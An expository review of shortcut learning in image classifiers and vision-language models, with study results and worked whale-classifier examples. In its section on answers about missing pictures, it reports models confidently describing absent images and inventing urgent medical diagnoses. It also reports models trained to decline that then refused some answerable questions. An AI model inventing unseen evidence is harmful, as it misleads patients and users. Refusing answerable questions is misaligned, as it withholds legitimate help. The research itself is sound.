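The two searches found spurious features in 23% and 36% of ImageNet's categories. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many categories really have them. The broader definition and the search method both contribute to the difference. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, the five leading neurons for "hummingbird" responded to largely the same photographs, so the search by single neurons missed the feeder.

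Wang, Moayeri and colleagues next ranked the photographs within each category. For each spurious neuron, they measured how many standard deviations its response to a photograph lay above or below the category's average, then averaged the results across all the spurious neurons. Otters in rippling water ranked highest and otters on land lowest. The researchers then compared the accuracy of 89 networks on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked photographs in each category. Every network did worse on the photographs without the spurious features, by 10 to 30%.

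The networks also tended to have trouble with the same categories. The average correlation between two networks' accuracy gaps across categories was 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large between categories as between networks. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues conclude that a network's reliance on spurious features depends much more on its training data than on how it learns.

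That reading is plausible, but the correlation could also come from the photographs themselves, since all 89 networks were tested on the same ones. If the ten otters on land happened to be small or blurred, every network would do badly on them, whether or not it used water as a cue.

In 15.7% of the categories, the networks did better without the spurious feature. The most extreme example given is "car wheel", where average accuracy was 54.2% lower on the photographs in which the spurious feature, the body of a car, was strongest. A picture of a whole car is evidence for "car wheel", but stronger evidence for one of ImageNet's many categories of car. In the five categories with the largest reversals, 80% of the photographs at the top of the ranking contained objects from several categories, compared with 8% at the bottom. Many of these errors are therefore due as much to the labels as to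 the networks.

The same method found associations in collections of faces. In CelebA, the portraits with blond hair that most activated one neuron showed people of one apparent race, and those that least activated it showed people of another. In UTKFace, a suit and tie counted towards "male" and the colour pink towards "female". These findings show which features contribute to the score, but not how many people a classifier would mislabel because of them.

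### Five per cent of the pixels

A person can recognise feeders, water and neckties once someone points them out, but Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that networks can also classify by patterns that mean nothing to a person. They first used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories. They removed pixels from a whole picture one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least, until only 5%, or about 51 pixels, remained.

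The networks classified these remnants as accurately as the full pictures and were slightly more confident about them. Carter and colleagues then trained new networks only on remnants and tested them on the remnants of other pictures. Accuracy was almost as high as with full pictures. The same was true on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels missing, where the pixels sufficient for a confident answer often lay along the borders.

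The remnants may hold more information than you would expect from 51 pixels, because a trained network guided the selection. The surviving pixels support the network's answer, so their positions alone can help reveal it. Pixels chosen at random were significantly less useful.

The patterns also differed from one network to another. One ResNet-18 classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18, trained on the same pictures from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. Two networks of other designs scored 29.2% and 27.5%, where random guessing would give 10%. The feeder, by contrast, misled all four networks that Neuhaus and colleagues tried. The pixel study is therefore good evidence that a high test score does not show what a network uses, but weaker evidence for a shortcut shared by all networks trained on the collection.

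### Polar bears on grass

Current image-text models are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures from the web, far more than ImageNet contains. CLIP, one family of these models, can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with sentences such as "A photo of a vulture" and choosing the closest match.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal, a test for these models, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They downloaded 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, removed the unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy"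 group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group. CounterAnimal has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | snow | 97.6% | grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | water | 93.6% | earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | water | 79.7% | sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | sky | 87.8% | tree | 41.8% |
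| Dung beetle | earth | 56.9% | hand | 17.0% |

The researchers chose the groups using the same model that produced these accuracies, which exaggerates the differences. With 100 photographs in each group, a 5-point difference could easily arise by chance, but the 46-point difference for the vultures could not. Over all 45 animals, this model's accuracy fell by 30.2 points, from 67.1% to 37.0%. Accuracy fell by 22 to 24 points for CLIP models of the same design trained on three other collections. The selection may therefore account for some of the 30-point drop, but most of the drop also appears in models that were not used to choose the groups.

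### Whether the hard photographs are simply harder

A vulture in the sky spreads its wings against a plain background, while one in a tree may sit hunched behind branches. Even a classifier that didn't use the background at all could be less accurate on photographs of vultures in trees.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by cutting out the animals and putting them on plain grey. If the background had caused the whole drop, the two groups should then have been equally easy, but for a larger CLIP model the gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the backgrounds matter, but that the hard photographs may also be about 8 to 10 points harder for other reasons.

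The same treatment raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.0%, so it works when the background is the known problem. But it also cropped and enlarged each animal, which would help with distant animals, and it used the correct label to decide which part of the picture to keep. The background may therefore not account for all of the 6.5 points that disappeared.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, used heatmaps to sort CLIP's errors by cause. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The researchers attributed only 6.23% of the errors on the easy photographs and 7.26% of those on the hard ones to the background. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

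This probably understates the effect of the background. The heatmaps show which parts of the picture supported the wrong answer. If CLIP normally relies on snow to recognise a polar bear, it may fail on grass because the snow is missing, which a heatmap cannot show. Background can also determine which of two similar animals the model picks, as the clouds determined whether the answer was "whale" or "no whale" in the log-odds calculation, even if most of the evidence for either answer comes from the animal.

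Agarwal and colleagues also changed the backgrounds of existing photographs. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, with almost no drop in three categories and a drop of more than 50 points in three others. As with pasted pictures, the editing may cause part of the drop, and some combinations, such as a locomotive in a living room, are rare in real photographs.

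Together, these studies make it very likely that CLIP uses backgrounds to recognise animals, but they do not establish how much of the 46-point drop for vultures comes from the tree behind the bird and how much from the way it sits.

### Larger models and larger collections

CounterAnimal also gives some evidence on the effect of model size. The next table lists CLIP models of increasing size, all trained on the same 2 billion captioned pictures. The last column is the error rate on the hard photographs divided by the error rate on the easy ones.

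| Model, from smallest to largest | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, and report that this holds after adjusting for overall accuracy. The drop in accuracy from easy to hard backgrounds is half as large for the largest model as for the smallest. But the largest model makes almost twice as many errors per photograph on hard backgrounds as on easy ones, so the table could also mean that larger models recognise animals better on all backgrounds but depend on backgrounds about as much as smaller ones do.

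Adding more pictures of the same kind helped much less, as expected from the arithmetic of the whale boats. When the training collection grew from 400 million to 2 billion pictures, the drop shrank from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 points for ViT-L/14. Choosing the pictures more carefully helped more. A ViT-L/14 trained on a strictly filtered collection of about 1 billion pictures had a drop of only 9.4 points.

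Results on Spurious ImageNet suggest that some larger collections help because they give the misleading object its own category. ImageNet-21k, an extended version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, has one for bird feeders, so a network learning from it has to tell feeders from hummingbirds. Training on it first raised one network's score from 0.80 to 0.91 and another's from 0.85 to 0.92. Some features, such as the flag for "flagpole" and the shop front for "bookshop", remained a serious problem. Models trained on web collections of up to billions of pictures did no better, scoring from about 0.88 to 0.92.

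Comparisons between families of models depend heavily on how the test was built. On CounterAnimal, ordinary ImageNet classifiers often had smaller drops than CLIP models of the same design. For ViT-B/16, for instance, the drop was 10.0 points for the ImageNet classifier and 14 to 21 for the CLIP models. However, those photographs were chosen using a CLIP model's failures. On a test that included 50 spurious features found by Neuhaus and colleagues in ImageNet, *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers, and larger versions of CLIP did better. CLIP had more trouble on that test with writing in the picture and with ambiguous words such as "crane" (the bird or the machine).

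### Traces of the camera

One possible source of the shortcut in the whale example was a camera that made every sky look pale. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that many models pick up such differences even when people cannot see them. They tested 47 image encoders, the part of a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers for later steps to use, and trained simple classifiers to predict technical details about the picture from those numbers. With encoders trained on pictures and text, the classifiers identified a picture's level of JPEG compression more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among the six levels.

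People photograph different things with different cameras, so a classifier could guess the camera from the subject. To prevent this, the researchers covered the central 95% of each photograph, which left too little to recognise any object. The classifiers still picked the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time with every image-text encoder, and more than 30% of the time with some. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

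To test whether this affects recognition, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder was given one photograph and had to find its partner among photographs of other things. The encoders did worse when the photographs of other things came from the same type of camera as the given one, which made them look more similar to it. In one case, a nearly perfect success rate fell below 85%. The two photographs to be matched stayed the same and only the camera used for the others changed, so harder pictures cannot explain the drop.

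In the follow-up paper *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) traced the effect to associations in the training collections. Among 40 million web pictures with camera data, those with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than those about plots of land, presumably because spectators sit far from the pitch. In ImageNet, compression differs slightly between categories. The researchers measured this association with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and found 0.047 for the standard ImageNet and 0.067 for the larger ImageNet-21k. Unrelated variables would give roughly 0.03 and 0.04 in collections of these sizes, but the association is still stronger in ImageNet-21k after allowing for that. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were also more sensitive to compression and camera.

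Small differences in how people trained these networks could have contributed, so Stojnić and colleagues also varied the association directly. They gave each ImageNet category its own compression setting and varied how often its pictures used that setting. The more often they did, the more the trained network depended on compression, and when the association was strong, the network was less accurate on ordinary test pictures. They also selected web pictures to strengthen or weaken the association between camera settings and subject, with a similar effect. The network trained on the strongest association was the most affected by the type of camera and the worst at recognising objects.

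### From one hospital to another

Medical images also contain traces of where they were taken, and hospitals differ in how ill their patients are. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays to test how well networks trained to detect pneumonia carried over between three hospital systems. Neuhaus and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did badly at other hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital its training data came from.

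A made-up example shows why recognising the hospital helps a classifier in training. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and pneumonia appears in 300 from the first but only 20 from the second. A classifier that recognises the hospital and ignores the lungs will rank every X-ray from the first hospital as more suspicious. About 94% of the X-rays with pneumonia come from that hospital, compared with 42% of those without. The classifier therefore has an AUC of 0.76 on the combined collection, which looks like a modest ability to detect pneumonia. On X-rays from either hospital alone, or from a third one, its AUC is 0.5. The hospital is a confounder, like the season in the whale example.

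*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports a similar finding about another disease. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues cite it as an example of the risk in moving medical systems between hospitals. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in photographs when dermatologists already suspected cancer. Outside medicine, Neuhaus and colleagues mention a classifier that failed to recognise a cow on a beach because there was no grass. They take the case from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* by Beery, van Horn and Perona (2018), a study of animals photographed by automatic cameras in the wild.

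These classifiers date from 2021 or earlier. They are evidence that shortcuts have affected serious applications, but a hospital choosing a system today could not use them to estimate its risk.

### Answers about missing pictures

Newer systems that answer questions about pictures can take a shortcut by relying on the question alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from late 2025 questions such as which type of fracture was visible in an X-ray, but attached no picture. Across 200 questions, the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing picture without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With instructions of the kind that benchmarks often add, most did so 90 to 100% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from missing medical images,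 it often named conditions that need urgent treatment, including heart attacks and melanoma.

A model that describes a missing picture might still use a real one properly, so Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the pictures. Without them, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses, because most of the questions are multiple choice. For GPT-5.1, the study gives enough detail on three benchmarks to subtract the score expected from random guessing.

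| Benchmark | With pictures | Without pictures | Random choice | Share of the gain over random choice that remains without pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, academic subjects | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% | 45% |
| MicroVQA, microscopy | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, medicine | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% | 52% |

GPT-5.1 could therefore achieve about half of its improvement over guessing from the text alone. Some of that may be legitimate, since a medical question can describe a patient's symptoms as well as refer to a scan. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that the models never use the pictures.

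They also trained a small language model that cannot process pictures on questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test set, it beat all the leading image-text models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison favours the small model because it was trained on questions from the same benchmark and could learn their patterns. But those patterns also make the benchmark a poor test of the ability to read X-rays, since a system can earn the top score with a rule that would be useless in a hospital.

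Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without being given the picture. On MicroVQA this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with pictures fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Random guessing would be expected to score 20%, so the lower figure cannot be a fair measure of how well the model interprets pictures. The procedure also removes questions that a model got right by luck, and keeps those whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the cleaned benchmarks only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

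Later work in 2026 found the same behaviour in more models. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, measured rates between 57.3% and 75.0% in 14 models, using 19,004 samples from ten subject areas. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reduced the rates in ten models from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18% by training the models to refuse when the evidence was missing. The trained models no longer described blank pictures. Most of the remaining failures involved real pictures of the right kind that were not the ones the question was about. The models also began to refuse some questions whose pictures were suitable.

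## How well methods for finding shortcuts work

A team that suspects a classifier relies on clouds can change the sky in a photograph and see whether the classifier's answer changes. The harder test of a method is whether it can find a shortcut that its user has not thought of. Nobody had suspected the hummingbird feeders in ImageNet, for example, or the bubbles in the insect photographs.

### Three ways to make a heatmap

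The simplest way to make a heatmap is to slide a box across the photograph and record how much the output changes at each position, as Lau did with his right whales. The colour of the box can matter as much as what it covers. The classifier from the log-odds calculation combines a cloud cue that matches the label 95% of the time with a whale cue that matches it 90% of the time. It gives a clearly seen whale under a cloudy sky a 99% probability of "whale", and covering the whale lowers this to 68%. If the classifier treats a box over the sky as clear sky, the probability falls to 32%, and the heatmap correctly shows the sky as more important. If the box is grey and the classifier treats it as cloud, the probability stays at 99%, and the heatmap shows only the whale.

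Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removes parts of the picture instead of covering them. A vision transformer is a network that cuts a picture into patches and can still give an answer when one is missing. Kang leaves out each patch in turn and checks whether the patches that most affect the answer lie on the object. On ImageNet, networks of the same design differed substantially in how much they relied on things other than the object, depending on how they were trained.

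Gradient-based maps need no box and show how fast the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. A computer can calculate this for all pixels at once. When the classifier is very confident, small changes hardly affect the probability, because its gradient is proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at p = 50% but only 0.006 for the cloudy whale. Taking the gradient of the log-odds instead avoids this problem.

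A gradient also measures what would change the answer, which may differ from what produced it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues showed this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), using a network that played the video game Breakout. The gradients were strongest around the ball rather than on it, because moving the ball there would change the output most. The researchers preferred layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions. Repeating this down to the pixels gives each pixel a share of the score.

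*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which works with any classifier because it needs only the outputs. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and makes many copies with randomly chosen patches greyed out. It records the classifier's output for each copy and fits a simple formula that estimates the output by adding up a weight for every visible patch, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation.

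For a cloudy whale photograph with two patches, and a grey that the classifier treats as clear sky, the formula would attribute 67 percentage points to the sky and 32 to the whale. If the classifier treated the grey as cloud, the formula would attribute nothing to the sky. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that patches cannot explain every classifier, such as one that labels sepia photographs "retro" because of the tone of the whole picture. A camera that made every whale photograph look pale would cause the same problem.

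### The husky and the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people, using a deliberately bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On another 60 photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" if not, whatever the animal looked like.

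The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier was right about eight and wrong about a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

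| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, or taken the repeated questions as a hint. Snow was also fairly easy to guess, since 12 students had thought of it beforehand and the ten photographs included an exception of each kind. The study is good evidence that a heatmap can help people confirm a visible shortcut they already partly suspect.

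### A watermark on the horses

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small local patterns. The two classifiers recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright watermark.

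The researchers confirmed this by editing photographs. When they removed the watermark from a picture of a horse, the older classifier no longer recognised the animal. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, that classifier labelled the picture "horse". Removing the watermark hardly affected the neural network. People had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the watermarks.

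Looking at heatmaps one by one had been enough to find the watermark, but it takes too long for a large collection, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to sort them. A program makes a heatmap for every photograph in a category, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. A measure of how well the groups separate indicates which categories to examine more closely. In the older classifier's horse category, the program found four groups: horses with riders, watermarks in upright photographs, watermarks in wide photographs, and the wooden hurdles of riding competitions.

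The clustering also found a shortcut in the neural network that the team had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories. The network needed square pictures, so the software had padded photographs by repeating the pixels at the edge. In photographs of aeroplanes this mostly produced strips of plain blue, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

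Watermarks and padding stay in roughly the same place, which probably makes them easier to cluster than a cue that moves around the frame. Clouds would probably be easy to cluster too, since they are nearly always at the top. A person still has to decide which clusters are a problem. Hurdles, for instance, are useful context at a riding competition but misleading almost anywhere else.

### When the user does not know what to look for

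The main negative result comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. To make faulty models, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one category. They called a model faulty if adding the same feature to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into that category, and sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

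Researchers tested four gradient-based methods. When a picture contained the tag, the heatmaps usually highlighted it if the model used it, but they also tended to highlight it if the model ignored it. The next table gives the similarity between the heatmap and an ideal one that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical.

| Method | Hand X-rays, tag used | Hand X-rays, tag ignored | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag ignored |
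|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dogs, a plain gradient map marked the tag slightly more clearly in the sound model than in the faulty one, so anyone who saw the sound model's heatmap would have raised a false alarm. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

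Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. Besides heatmaps, they tested TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names, and a ranking of the training photographs that most influenced an answer. The table shows median ratings.

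| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training photographs | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people using TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when they were warned. People who saw heatmaps rated the faulty model 3 and the sound one 4, while those who saw only the models' answers rated both at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the heatmaps made people unsure about the faulty model without showing them what was wrong with it. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, sums up the result more mildly, concluding that heatmaps help people detect shortcuts, but only under some conditions.

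### Whether the heatmaps contain the answer

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps of faulty and sound models on pictures without the tag, which might be the only pictures a user has. On the hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave similarities between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers class as weak. The heatmaps therefore differed, but a user could not have known whether a shortcut caused the difference.

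Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that such differences contain usable information. For each of three planted signals (a square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models, using two collections of simple pictures of shapes. They trained another classifier to tell from a single heatmap which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on models that had not been used in its training. It was right 72 to 83% of the time on one collection and 99 to 100% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second collection it succeeded even with pictures that had no planted signal and came from unaffected categories, in which people could see nothing suspicious.

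This shows that a shortcut can leave traces throughout a model's heatmaps, but it only partly answers the objection. The classifier had learned from 70 faulty models with the same planted signal, so it was not detecting an unknown shortcut. A team with one whale classifier has no such set of examples to train on.

Heatmaps are also less useful when a model misclassifies a photograph because something is missing from it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers trained a model on pictures in which a small patch marked the sheep. The model then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A standard heatmap of such a picture could not show the missing patch, but tracing the answer back to the training pictures that had influenced it did reveal the patch. For a misclassified whale under a clear sky, the same approach would lead to the training photographs of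 whales under cloudy skies.

Trained heatmap programs may need adjusting to each new classifier. *Learn to Rank* (2026) added a white circle to every training picture of sunglasses. A heatmap program trained on the original network at first highlighted ordinary features of the picture, and began highlighting the circle only over several rounds of adjustment to the network trained on the altered pictures.

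People may also fail to recognise a cue even when a heatmap marks it. For example, models can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, although people often cannot see the signs. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025) replace inspection by eye with correlations between rankings of image regions, which indicate the regions linked to an attribute such as sex. The user still has to name the attribute. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also tests whether changing the marked regions, or the network's features there, affects performance.

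### Shortcuts learned without labels

Many classifiers now start from a network that learned without labels for the task, such as CLIP. If that network depends on a shortcut, every classifier built on it may depend on it too. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for such shortcuts. The method takes two pictures that a network treats as similar and divides the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each picture. With two photographs of whales under cloudy skies, it could show whether the similarity came from the whales or the skies.

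They built a COVID-19 detector on a medical version of CLIP, using X-rays from two sources. Its overall accuracy was 88.6%, with both classes weighted equally. It classified every X-ray from one source correctly, but reported COVID-19 in ten of the 25 healthy test cases from the other. With so few cases, that 40% error rate is a rough figure. The analysis showed that the network treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of writing on the pictures. Calculating accuracy separately for each source would also have exposed the problem, but only to someone who had recorded the sources.

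The general version of CLIP linked photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues put the logo on every test picture of a truck, CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The accuracy of a network trained with labels fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%. Two other networks trained without labels did not use the logo, but they linked pictures of fish by the people holding them. They lost 3.6 and 7.5 points on a test where the presence of a person no longer helped identify the kind of fish.

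The largest effect appeared in a simple program that looked for manufacturing defects by comparing each product photograph with pictures of faultless products. The program relied partly on very fine detail in irrelevant areas of the photographs. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smoothed out this detail, the program went from missing 4% of defects to missing 26%. Kauffmann and colleagues present their study as the first to show that such effects are widespread in learning without labels, although *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found them in every defect-finding model it examined.

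### Changing the picture

Editing a photograph tests directly whether a feature affects the answer. Adebayo and colleagues used a test of this kind to identify faulty models. For the whale classifier, the team would take clear-sky photographs labelled "no whale", paint in clouds and count how many answers change to "whale". If clouds match the label 95% of the time in training, all the answers change. If they match 80% of the time, none change, but adding clouds still raises the probability of "whale" for empty water from 3% to 31%. Recording the probabilities as well as the labels would reveal this weaker dependence on clouds.

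As with the pasted backgrounds, the edit itself might affect the classifier's answer, so the team should also repaint the sky with the same weather it had before.

To make a visual counterfactual, a program might start with a photograph of empty water under a clear sky and adjust the pixels step by step to raise the classifier's probability of "whale", while keeping the changes small and the picture realistic. If clouds appear, the team has found a possible shortcut without having to guess it first. This is how fingers appeared in the altered pictures of tench. If the picture is not required to stay realistic, the search may find only the invisible changes of an adversarial example.

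*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) describes a case where counterfactuals are more informative than a heatmap. Three gradient-based methods highlighted the same area around the nose for both a big-nose classifier and a pointy-nose classifier. But when the faces were altered, the two classifiers' outputs moved in opposite directions. Like the tench pictures, though, a counterfactual does not show how often the feature misleads the classifier.

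### Searching the errors

Other methods look for groups of photographs in which errors are common. Suppose the team tests the 95% classifier on 1,000 held-out photographs with the original mixture, and it misses 25 whales, all under clear skies. A program can write a caption for each photograph and look for words that are more common among the errors. "Clear sky" would describe all 25 missed whales and none of the 475 that the classifier found.

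In *WASP*, Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues (2024) describe an existing method, B2T, as working from errors in this way. Its main weakness, they point out, is that it needs photographs that contradict the shortcut. If every whale in the collection had a cloudy sky behind it, the classifier would make no such errors and the search would find nothing. The search can also find something other than a shortcut. For example, distant whales would form a group with many errors because they are hard to see.

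### Naming the shortcut in words

WASP, the method that Păduraru and colleagues propose instead, examines what a classifier has learned rather than its mistakes. It uses the fact that CLIP turns both pictures and words into lists of numbers that can be compared. For the whale photographs it would work as follows:

1. Give the final layer of the classifier one list of weights for each label, starting with CLIP's numbers for the words "whale" and "no whale".
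2. Train that layer on the photographs. If clouds help, the weights for "whale" move towards CLIP's numbers for words about clouds.
3. Write captions for the training photographs and extract the key phrases.
4. Use a language model and a dictionary of related words to remove phrases about the whale itself, such as "tail fluke".
5. Rank the remaining phrases by how much closer they are to the weights for one label than to those for the label they match least, and keep the top ones.

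In ImageNet, the method linked firefighters to the label "fire truck". A version of CLIP trained on ImageNet then gave this label to a picture with a peafowl at the centre and no truck.

To compare methods, Păduraru and colleagues added the phrases each method found to the descriptions that CLIP uses to classify pictures. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 35.2% to 50.3% with WASP and to 48.1% with B2T. The two-point difference is about the size of the sampling error for that group, so it is weak evidence that WASP is better. On CelebA, WASP raised worst-group accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.1%. The test is indirect, because it measures whether the phrases help CLIP, not whether the list of shortcuts is complete.

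WASP's more important advantage is that it does not need exceptions, so it could report "cloudy sky" even if every whale photograph were cloudy. But it can only find what the captions mention, which probably excludes compression and other traces of the camera. It also treats every phrase unrelated to the label's meaning as a possible shortcut, so a person should still check the list.

*SpurLens* (2025) automatically looks for shortcuts in language models that accept pictures. The paper also tests simple classifiers trained on the output of one such model's image-processing part. Their performance differed between pictures with and without the misleading cue by about as much as the full model's, which suggests that much of the problem arises before the language part is involved.

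Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, so that each is easier to interpret. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats these features as hypotheses to test. If one responded to clouds, the team could switch it off and see whether the whale classifier's answers changed. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the connections between concepts inside vision transformers and automatically searches them for concepts that a model relies on but that rarely appear with the object in unbiased conditions. This definition of a shortcut assumes that someone knows what unbiased conditions look like. The paper's examples include "hummingbird" and "freight car", two labels for which neural PCA had already found shortcuts.

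### An order of tests for the whale classifier

A sensible first test is to paint water over the whale in each photograph, because this requires no hypothesis about the clouds. If the classifier still labels the picture "whale", something else in it is enough to produce that label. If the label changes, it depends on the whale, but the sky could still affect the classifier's confidence.

The team can then split the held-out photographs by sky, boat, day and camera and measure accuracy in each group. A held-out set of 200 would contain about five whales under a clear sky. Missing all five would be strong evidence of a problem, because a classifier that finds 90% of such whales would miss all five only once in 100,000 tries. Finding four of the five would prove little, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Low accuracy on the clear-sky whales would not prove that the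 sky is the reason.

To find the reason, the team should change the weather in the sky and, as a control, repaint the sky with the same weather. If only the change of weather affects the answer, the classifier uses the sky in those photographs. If neither edit has any effect, the team can rule out only the sky. The table shows the expected results for the two classifiers in the log-odds calculation, assuming that the whale cue responds to every visible whale in the edited photographs.

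| Test | Clouds match the label 95% of the time | Clouds match 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Paint out a whale under clouds | still "whale", 68% | "no whale", 31% |
| Paint clouds over empty water | changes to "whale", 1% to 68% | still "no whale", 3% to 31% |
| Paint a clear sky behind a cloudy whale | changes to "no whale", 99% to 32% | still "whale", 97% to 69% |
| Photographs from the new coast | 50% correct | 90% correct |

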